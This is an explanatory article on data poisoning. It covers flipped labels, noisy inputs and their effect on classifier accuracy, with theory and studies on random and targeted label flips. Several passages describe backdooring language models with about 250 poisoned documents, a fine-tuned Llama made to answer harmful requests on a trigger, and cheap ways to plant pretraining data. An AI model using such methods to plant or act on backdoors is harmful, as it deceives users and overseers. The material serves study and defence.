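# Data poisoning by flipped labels and added noise: effects on accuracy and on privacy

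## What it means to corrupt a share of the training data

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding to the data used to train a machine-learning model. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input, such as an email or an X-ray, and return one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". To build a classifier, developers collect records, each an input paired with its label, and use an algorithm to fit the model to them. Someone who can change some of the records can therefore change the model without touching its code.

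### How a classifier learns, and how damage shows

A classifier uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for each possible label. Training compares these probabilities with the label on each record and assigns a penalty, called the loss. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p(y | x) for an input x with label y. It is close to zero when the model gives the recorded label a probability near 1, and very large when that probability is near 0. The algorithm changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the training loss, which is the average loss over all records.

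Suppose a partly trained filter gives a lottery scam a 99% probability of being spam. The loss is 0.01 if the message is labelled "spam" and 4.6 if it is labelled "legitimate". The false label pulls the filter's score towards the wrong answer 99 times as hard as the correct label pulls it towards the right one, because the algorithm cannot distinguish a false label from a hard case. Correctly labelled copies can still outweigh the false one. If the training set holds a hundred copies of the scam and one is mislabelled, the loss is lowest at a spam probability of 99%, so the filter still blocks the message. It lets the message through only once more than half of the copies are mislabelled. Real records are rarely identical, so the effect of false labels depends heavily on which records the attacker picks.

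A low training loss does not prove that a model is good. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that large neural networks can memorise odd or poisoned records with little effect on the rest of their behaviour. Developers therefore hold back some records as a test set and report test accuracy, the share of those records that the model classifies correctly.

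The test set has to be clean, because a corrupted one can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. Take a two-class filter that is right 95% of the time and a test set in which a tenth of the labels are wrong at random. The measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, well below the true figure. Overstated accuracy is more dangerous. If an attacker relabels every advertisement for one pharmacy as legitimate before the developers split off the test set, the trained filter lets the pharmacy through and the test counts each of those mistakes as a success. For this reason, *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by the then head of Google's anti-abuse research, recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must get right before launch.

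### Flipped labels and noisy inputs

Label flipping gives a training record a wrong label and leaves the input unchanged. For example, a lottery scam message keeps its original text but is labeled "legitimate".

Noise injection changes the input and keeps the label. Suppose a temperature sensor on a pump reads 71.2 °C and the record is labeled "normal". The attacker adds 3.7 degrees, so the record now pairs 74.9 °C with "normal". The added noise may be random or calculated to do harm. A reviewer who checks only the labels would find nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues class such changes as input modification, also known as clean-label attacks. They put attacks that change both input and label, or that invent whole records, in a separate class.

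In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Each token is therefore both the label for the text before it and part of the input for predicting later tokens, so someone who plants a false sentence on a web page corrupts both inputs and labels.

### What an attacker may be able to do

Researchers describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge, as Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does in his presentation of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning can serve several of the goals he lists. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on all inputs until the system is useless. Other attacks cause particular errors, such as mistaking one class for another. Poisoning can also target privacy by making it easier to tell from the model's behaviour whether a given record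 was in its training set (membership inference).

An attacker's most basic capability is write access to the training data. An intruder in a company's database can alter existing records, while a member of the public can usually only add new ones and may not control their labels. Added records can do serious damage even when they are labeled correctly. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the mailing list of the SpamBayes spam filter, passed on a laboratory study in which attackers made the filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They filled spam with huge numbers of dictionary words. When the recipient correctly marks such a message as spam, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

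An attacker who knows the training data and the type of model can calculate which changes would do the most damage. An attacker without that knowledge may still do substantial damage by working out the changes on a substitute. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that chooses which labels to change by solving an optimisation problem, and its choices also work against models whose internals the attacker cannot see.

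Timing is the last of these powers. An attacker who gets one chance, before a single round of training, has to guess what will work. If the operators retrain the system on fresh data every week, the attacker can try again each week after seeing how the last attempt went.

### The poisoning rate and its denominator

The poisoning rate α is the number of corrupted records divided by the total number of records in the training set. If an attacker alters k of n records, α = k/n, and if the attacker adds k records to n clean ones, α = k/(n + k). The two rates are nearly equal when k is much smaller than n, but adding 5,000 records to 10,000 gives a rate of one third, while altering 5,000 of 10,000 gives a rate of one half and also destroys 5,000 good records. A reported rate of "50% poisoning" is therefore ambiguous unless the study also states whether records were altered or added.

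A poisoning rate measured over the whole training set can also hide a concentrated attack. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 patient records, 300 of which are labeled with a rare disease, and an attacker flips 50 of those 300 labels to "healthy". The poisoning rate is 0.5% over the whole set but 17% within the rare-disease class. The second figure is a much better guide to how the classifier will perform on patients with the disease.

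Fifty bad records make up a larger share of a hospital's archive than of a web crawl, so smaller datasets are easier to corrupt. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that models in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than large chatbots because they often rely on narrower data and fewer checks. The article gives no measurements to support this.

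### Accidents, poisoning and backdoors

Many wrong labels are accidental, and they look the same as labels an attacker has changed. Annotators get tired, and some records are ambiguous enough that careful experts disagree about them. These accidents can reduce accuracy, but a poisoner can place the same number of errors where they do more damage.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants records that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with some unwanted behaviour. The finished model shows that behaviour when the trigger appears in its input and otherwise works normally, so its accuracy on a clean test set need not fall. Unlike an indiscriminate attack, which aims to lower accuracy, a backdoor is meant to leave it unchanged.

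The best-known recent result on poisoning concerns a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, so a model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this through perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as visibly broken output. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 the attack did not work.

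People were surprised that the number of poisoned documents needed did not grow with the size of the model. The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the 250 documents fell from 0.0035% of all tokens at 600 million parameters to 0.00016% at 13 billion, but the backdoor worked just as well. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a finished model. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

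The number 250 should not be applied to flipped labels, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish after a trigger, not lost accuracy, and their attacker wanted the model to stay otherwise intact. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution. The trigger probably matters too, because the phrase is absent from clean text, so adding more clean text does not contradict the association, while every correctly labelled scam contradicts a mislabelled one. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives all the training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, which switched the output from English to German.

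However, corrupting a small share of the data can have an effect even without a trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a language-model dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. A clean test set is necessary, but it reveals only damage to the knowledge or abilities it tests.

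### Where write access comes from

Few organisations produce all their training data themselves, and each outside source gives an attacker a possible way to corrupt it. Some sources let an attacker change only the labels. Companies pay crowd workers or contractors to label records, and Souly and colleagues observe that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, though they add that the feasibility of this has been studied less. Users also supply labels when they report spam or abuse.

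Joint training, known as federated learning, gives attackers another way to corrupt training data. For example, several hospitals might train one shared model while each keeps its records in-house. A dishonest partner can corrupt its own contribution, and the others cannot inspect it, which Zhao and colleagues say complicates detection and accountability.

Poisoned data can also come from open datasets, data vendors and scraped web pages. Some image datasets consist of links, which can stay in the dataset after their domains expire. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind, by spending about $60 on expired domains.

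An attacker can poison training data by commenting on web pages that other people own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a language model's training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they inserted comments into stored copies of such pages, 72% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of all documents. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to comment on somewhat under 200,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. The estimate comes from a simulation, not from posting on live sites, and it assumes that the sites' spam defences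 would not block the comments.

Graf and colleagues also measured the effect of such text by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which a tiny share of the tokens praised one company over a rival, then checking which company the models favoured in new comparisons. For the largest model, the favoured company's score rose from 52.5% to 63.7% with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, and to 71.5% with 0.1%. Most of the shift disappeared after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, which left the scores at about 54%, against 51.3% for a clean model.

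### Attempts outside the laboratory

Attackers have tried to corrupt the training data of working systems, but the published accounts do not measure any loss of accuracy. The clearest case of label flipping comes from Gmail, where spammers reported masses of their own spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn from the reports. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not disclose whether any of them affected the filter. To defend against such attacks, he recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic before release.

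Poison Fountain is a protest project against AI companies. Participating website owners route requests from AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, to a service that generates new faulty text and code for each request. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported its launch in January 2026, while Zhang and colleagues date the release to December 2025. On its website, the project says it aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The claim that its members work at major US AI companies rests on a single anonymous source, whom Landymore quotes from *The Register*.

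In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 of them by hand. They found errors such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of the code samples, and 69.6% of the texts also contained errors. They then ran the material through public filtering pipelines, which developers use to clean training data. One widely used code pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text, and the filters that removed text did so because of its format rather than its errors.

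Poisoned material that could pass a filter still has to be collected first. Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed in the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026. That is well short of 250, and the comparison if anything overstates the project's potential, because the 250 documents all taught one trigger, while Poison Fountain spreads unrelated errors over many topics. Poison Fountain's code would also have to reach public repositories, since the code pipeline draws on those and not on web pages. Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the output, so its effect on accuracy remains unmeasured. AI companies' private crawlers may have collected more, but those companies do not publish what they store.

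False posts can corrupt an AI search tool's answers without changing the model's training data, because the tool builds its answers from pages it retrieves at the time of the query. In June 2026, Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the search engine's AI-generated results had falsely announced the US president's death from rabies. The error came from a campaign by members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI models, who had been spreading a rabies hoax about the vice president. Nothing in Dellinger's account indicates that any model had learned the hoax.

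## Labels flipped at random

The simplest attacker changes labels without looking at the records, so every label has the same chance of being wrong, called the flip rate η. If an attacker picks 20% of the records at random and changes their labels, the flip rate and the poisoning rate α (the fraction of records altered) are both 0.2. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classes this case as noise and reserves the word "poisoning" for attackers who choose their records. Random flips are a useful baseline because their effect can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

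### Why the best classifier stays the best

Take a problem with two classes and a classifier with true error e, meaning that it gets a share e of correctly labelled records wrong. Now score it against labels with flip rate η. It disagrees with a label if it is wrong and the label is correct, which happens with probability e(1 − η), or if it is right and the label is false, which happens with probability (1 − e)η. The sum is

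measured error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

As long as η is below one half, the measured error rises linearly with the true error, so a classifier that is better on clean labels is also better, on average, on noisy ones. At η = 0.2, for instance, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% have measured errors of 23% and 26%. Both measured errors are high, but a developer with enough noisy records would still pick the better classifier. This holds even if none of the candidates is perfect.

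*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model of random flips and illustrated it with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches, some of which miss the hidden goods. If half of the search results are wrong at random, every rule the official might adopt has a measured error of 50%, so the results can't help the official choose between rules. If more than half are wrong, rules with a higher true error have a lower measured error, and the worst rule looks best.

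The flip rate has to be the same for every record. If it varies, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be wrong, even when the average rate is below one half. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two kinds of record, both of which truly belong to the positive class. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and has a false label 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90% and has a false label 48% of the time. The correct rule, which accepts both kinds, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that accepts only the second kind disagrees with 47.2%, so it fits the labels better despite being wrong about a tenth of the data.

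If the flip rate varies between records but stays below one half for each of them, the correct rule still has the lowest measured error. Diochnos considers this model more realistic, since experts find some records harder to label than others. However, the ranking of imperfect classifiers can change. Suppose one classifier errs on 5% of records, all of them ambiguous cases with a flip rate of 45%, and another errs on 4% of records, whose labels are always right. The second is more accurate, but its mistakes add 4 percentage points to its measured error, while the first classifier's mistakes add only half a point.

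### More than two classes

With K classes, assume that a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A classifier that is wrong about a record now agrees with a false label only if both have landed on the same wrong class, which happens with probability η/(K − 1). The measured error becomes

(1 − e)η + e(1 − η/(K − 1)) = η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))e.

The line slopes upwards as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand. It is so high because the false labels are spread across all the wrong classes. At η = 0.8 with ten classes, only 20% of the labels are correct, but each wrong class gets 8.9%, so the correct label is still the most common one. If all the false labels for a class went to a single wrong class instead, the limit would fall to 50%.

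Many experiments instead replace a share p of the labels with a class drawn at random from all K classes, including the true one. Some of the replaced labels therefore stay correct, and the flip rate is only p(K − 1)/K. This difference matters when comparing results across experiments.

### The price in data

Random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers but shrink the differences between their error rates. With two classes, flipping each label with probability η multiplies every difference in true error by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, each difference is 0.6 times as large. Because the random error in a rate measured on m records shrinks only as 1/√m, detecting the smaller difference takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many records. 10,000 records with flipped labels at that rate are therefore about as useful for comparing classifiers as 3,600 clean ones. The equivalent number of clean records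 is 6,400 at η = 0.1 and 400 at η = 0.4.

Angluin and Laird turned this into a theorem. A developer has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. In the form that Diochnos gives, the chosen rule has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of records is at least

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

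The proof compares the perfect rule, whose expected measured error is η, with the bad rules, whose true error is at least ε and whose expected measured error is at least η + ε(1 − 2η). If every rule's measured error on the training data is within ε(1 − 2η)/2 of its expected value, no bad rule can have a lower measured error than the perfect one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given rule's measured error differs from its expected value by more than that to 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). Adding up this bound over all N rules and setting the total to δ gives the formula.

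With a million candidate rules and both ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 14,000 records when η is close to zero and 38,900 when it is 0.2. If every label is correct, a method that eliminates a rule after a single contradiction needs far fewer records. Angluin and Laird give the number as ln(N/δ)/ε, or about 340 in this example, but one false label can make this method eliminate the correct rule. Most of the increase from 340 to 38,900 comes from a loose proof. Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

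No learning algorithm can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a lower bound on the number of records needed, of the order of d/((1 − 2η)²ε), where d measures the flexibility of the family of rules. This bound holds even for quantum algorithms. The figure of 3,600 is still a rule of thumb, because such bounds establish how fast the requirement grows, not the exact number of records.

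Learning from randomly flipped labels still takes less data than learning from labels whose errors follow no fixed pattern. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), the data requirement grows as d/ε under random flips and as d/ε² under arbitrary noise. Getting within one percentage point of the best possible classifier (ε = 0.01) therefore takes up to 100 times as much data under arbitrary noise.

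The developer does not need to know η in advance. A perfect rule has an expected measured error of η, and every other rule has a higher one, so the lowest measured error in a large sample estimates the flip rate. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on as an upper bound on η, drawing a larger sample each time, until the lowest measured error is safely below the bound. If no candidate rule is perfect, the estimate is too high because the best rule's own mistakes add to its measured error.

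Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, even when each rule simply accepts a record if it has every feature on some list. Practical training algorithms therefore minimise a smoother penalty such as cross-entropy, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

### Why trained models lose accuracy anyway

Nearest-neighbour classification shows most plainly how flipped labels reduce accuracy. The program stores the training records and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. Suppose two classes are so well separated that the nearest neighbours of any input all belong to its own class. With clean labels, the program makes no errors. If each label is flipped with probability η = 0.2, the nearest record's label is wrong 20% of the time, and so is the program's answer, however many records are collected.

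A majority vote among the five nearest records fails only when at least three of the five labels are false. The probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

so the error falls to 5.8%. A vote of 25 neighbours would bring it down to about 0.04%. With ten classes and scattered false labels, five neighbours already suffice for an error of about 1.4% if the program breaks ties at random, because the false votes seldom agree. Real classes overlap, however, and a vote that reaches too far takes in records from the wrong side of the border.

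The one-neighbour program agrees with every label in its training set, because each record is its own nearest neighbour. It therefore meets the theorem's condition on the rule, but it still gets a fifth of new inputs wrong. The theorem's guarantee never applies to this program because the list of candidate rules is too long. A program that can reproduce any labelling of m two-class records is in effect choosing among at least 2^m rules. Then ln N is at least 0.69m, and the formula requires more than m records however large m is.

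Large neural networks can also fit random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% in training, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only modestly longer than training on true ones.

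The team also replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random from all ten, which makes the flip rate 0.9p. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every p, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. The K-class formula implies that the best classifier is the same at every p below 1. The networks did not reach it because they memorised the exceptions as well as learning the remaining pattern, and an input that resembles a memorised exception can be given the same false label.

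Regularisation, a family of techniques meant to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its data, did not reliably prevent the networks from fitting random labels. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large parameters, prevented it in one network, but others fitted the random labels perfectly despite the penalty.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that these results do not mean deep networks fail to generalise, only that a network's architecture alone cannot explain its success on real data, and that an explanation must also include factors such as the structure of the data or the training algorithm's bias towards certain solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit does little harm when the labels are true but coincides with high test error when they are random.

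### When false labels outnumber true ones

A second set of experiments, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), seemed to contradict the first. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of images with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At that ratio, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, since a random label is right one time in ten. The flip rate was therefore 89%, just below the 90% that entirely random labels would give. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, classified 40% correctly.

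Harder datasets gave similar results at lower ratios of random to clean labels. With ten random labels for every clean one, a deep network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every clean one, a network's top five guesses included the correct class for 70% of the test images.

The difference from the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues is largely that Zhang's team altered existing labels, leaving fewer correct ones, while Rolnick and colleagues added mislabeled records and kept every correct label. Rolnick and colleagues found that having too few correct labels does more damage than having too many false ones.

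The number of correct labels needed still rose with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of records rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. Adding r random labels per clean one shrinks the gaps between classifiers by a factor of 1 + r, so under the squared penalty the total should grow by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.5. The two factors are close even though a neural network does not meet the formula's conditions, but two approximate thresholds on an easy dataset are weak evidence for a general law.

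Rolnick and colleagues attribute the robustness to how a network learns, which is by averaging the corrections from each record in a small batch. The corrections from randomly labeled records largely cancel out, leaving mostly those from correctly labeled ones. Consistent with this, larger batches made the network more robust, and noisier data needed smaller training steps. The team chose the best of several step sizes at each noise level, which a developer unaware of the noise might not do.

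The design made memorisation harder because most of the noisy records were repeats of the clean images. The same digit image could appear a hundred times with a hundred random labels, and no classifier can satisfy contradictory labels on identical images. To test whether this mattered, the team took 2,500 clean MNIST images and put the false labels on either repeats of those images or fresh ones. The results were essentially identical, so repetition made little difference on MNIST. The comparison did not cover photographs, which are harder to classify from few examples.

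How evenly the false labels were spread across the wrong classes also mattered, as the K-class formula predicts. With twenty noisy labels for every clean one, the team concentrated the false labels for each digit on particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed high until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. The team stresses that all these results concern noise without an adversary, and that clean labels are always better than the same number of noisy ones.

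### Measured losses at 5% to 20%

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured random flips at the lower rates that an attacker might achieve. They drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. Both sets have ten classes. They gave a random wrong label to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, chosen at random, and left the test labels clean. They trained three older kinds of classifier, and each accuracy comes from a single run with one random seed.

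| Test accuracy (%) | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
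| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

With 20% of MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy, the linear support vector machine (SVM) lost 4.95, and the random forest lost 0.75. All three were trained on the same false labels, and 20% is far below the 90% limit for ten classes, so the differences must come from how each model uses its data.

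Logistic regression and the linear SVM both compute a score for each class as a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant. With ten classes, that makes 7,850 adjustable numbers for 8,000 images, so the models can easily fit individual false labels. A clear 7 labelled "1" changes the weights a lot, and because the same weights are used for every image, the predictions for other digits change too.

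A random forest combines many decision trees, here 100, each of which sorts images through a series of yes-or-no questions about pixels. A single tree can fit false labels almost as closely as a one-neighbour program. But each tree learns from a different random sample of the records and uses different pixels, so a given false label causes errors on different test images in different trees. When the forest pools the trees' predictions, the correct ones outvote most of these errors, as with five neighbours. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this explanation, and they warn against assuming that random forests are robust to poisoning in general.

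The smallest differences in the table mean little. The forest's loss of 0.75 points on MNIST is 15 of the 2,000 test images, and the random choice of test images alone shifts an accuracy near 94% by about half a point. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, and the SVM scored slightly higher at 20% than at 10%. More false labels do not improve a classifier, so these reversals are almost certainly chance variation that would average out over repeated runs. The two linear models' losses at 20% are several times larger and appear on both datasets.

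The study also cannot separate the accuracy lost to a smaller effective dataset from the accuracy lost to memorising flipped labels. By the K-class formula, a flip rate of 0.2 shrinks the gaps between classifiers to 0.78 of their size, so 8,000 noisy images would be worth roughly 4,800 clean ones. Training each model on 4,800 clean images would show the loss from the smaller effective dataset, but Khan and Abusaqer did not run that comparison. They did not vary the size of the training set or include a neural network either, so the 7-point loss may not apply to other models or larger datasets.

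## Labels flipped where they do most harm

An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels has good reason not to pick them at random. The attacker's problem is to find the flips that give the trained model the highest error on clean data. With n training records and a poisoning rate α, the task is to

choose a set S of at most αn records so that error(h_S) is as high as possible,

where h_S is the classifier that training produces when the labels in S are wrong. One optimisation sits inside another here. The developer's algorithm minimises the training loss for whatever labels it receives, and the attacker has to choose the labels with that response in mind. With more than two classes, the attacker also has to choose a wrong label for each record in S.

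### A loss that more data cannot repair

A developer can overcome random flips with enough records, because they preserve the ranking of classifiers, but chosen flips can cause an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose the developer of a spam filter does not know whether users regard a certain kind of newsletter as spam (rule f) or as legitimate mail (rule g). The two rules label all other mail the same way. The newsletters make up a share 2α of all messages, say 10%, and the attacker can flip a share α of the labels, or 5%.

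The attacker flips each newsletter's label with probability one half and leaves all other labels alone, which uses the full 5% allowance on average. Each newsletter's label is then a fair coin toss whichever rule is true, and the other labels are the same under both rules. The training data therefore have the same distribution in both cases, so any learning algorithm is equally likely to produce a given classifier h. On every newsletter, h agrees with one rule and contradicts the other, so its error if f is true and its error if g is true add up to at least 2α. The expected error is therefore at least α under at least one of the two rules.

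Only a twentieth of all labels are false, but half of the newsletter labels are flipped. At that rate the labels carry no information, so even a billion records would not help. In a training set of 10,000, the number of flips would typically differ from 500 by about 22, so an attacker with a strict limit on flips would need to target a slightly smaller group of messages. The argument requires real doubt about which of the two rules is correct. A handful of trusted newsletter labels would resolve that doubt and remove the floor on error.

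The error is also limited when an idealised developer picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If the true rule is among the candidates, it disagrees with at most αn labels, and the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that. The two rules can differ only on records where at least one of them contradicts the label, so they differ on at most 2αn records. With enough data, the chosen rule's error therefore stays below roughly 2α. The attacker can come close to that limit by flipping slightly more than half of the newsletter labels, so that the wrong rule fits better.

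The unavoidable error is α if the classifier may answer at random and 2α if it may not. If all the newsletters are identical, a classifier with fixed answers gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, and its error in the worse case is 2α. A classifier that tosses a coin for each newsletter has an expected error of α in both cases.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit when the attacker adds records instead of altering them. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the limit for malicious noise, a model introduced by Kearns and Li. In this model, each record comes with probability β from an attacker who can choose both its input and its label. No algorithm with fixed answers can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β), however much data it has. To hide the truth about the newsletters, the attacker has to match each correctly labelled one with a copy carrying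 the opposite label. The training set has β/(1 − β) added records for every clean one, so the attacker can cancel out at most that share of the clean records.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs algorithms that use random answers to reach half this limit, ½β/(1 − β), and shows that no algorithm can do better. The following table compares the worst-case errors an attacker can force.

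| Share corrupted | Labels flipped, random answers allowed | Labels flipped, fixed answers | Records added, random answers allowed | Records added, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 12.5% | 25% |

At low rates, a chosen flip has about the same effect as two added records, because it removes a true label as well as creating a false one. The attacker who flips labels also chooses which records to corrupt, whereas under malicious noise they are selected by chance. In the model called "nasty noise", the attacker sees the whole dataset and then replaces any records. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that learning under nasty noise is at least as hard as learning under malicious noise at the same rate. Label flipping is a restricted form of nasty noise because it leaves the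 inputs unchanged.

Learning requires far more data as the malicious noise rate nears the limit at which learning becomes impossible. For a target error ε, that limit is ε/(1 + ε), or 9.1% when ε is 10%. If the actual rate is Δ below the limit, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the developer needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ records, where d is again the flexibility of the family of rules. With ε at 10%, raising the noise rate from 8.1% to 9.0% increases the first term from about 1,000 to about 120,000.

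### Searching for the worst labels

The newsletter argument proves that harmful flips exist, but an attacker still has to find them in a real dataset. The attacker can't try every combination, because there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100, and each requires its own training run. At a million runs per second, the search would take 17 million years.

The first attempts at a shortcut targeted SVMs, which security researchers were using for tasks such as spam filtering. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) presented what they called a preliminary investigation of an attacker who looks for the labels whose flipping most increases the error on a separate validation set. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) put the attacker's goal into a general optimisation framework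 and derived an algorithm that significantly reduced the accuracy of SVMs. The two groups then collaborated on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, in which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues formally defined the optimal attack and used heuristics to approximate it against SVMs with straight and curved class boundaries.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy search, which chooses one flip at a time. The attacker flips a single label, retrains the classifier, records the error on validation data, and restores the label. After doing this for every record, the attacker makes the most harmful flip permanent and repeats the process on the remaining records. Choosing 20 flips among 100 records takes 1,810 training runs. The search can miss the most harmful combination, because two flips that do little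 damage separately may do a lot together.

They tested the attack on three two-class problems: diagnosing breast tumours, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and detecting spam. The classifier was linear and minimised the hinge loss, the penalty that SVMs use. Each training set had only 100 records, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 for the tumours, 6.0 for the digits and 4.5 for spam.

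These factors are hard to compare with other results. A sixfold increase from a very small error may add fewer percentage points than a 2.8-fold increase from a larger one. The experiment had no group with random flips, which would also have raised the error, especially with so few records. The experiment also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the features, the loss function and the learning algorithm. Paudice and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic in practice but useful for finding the worst case.

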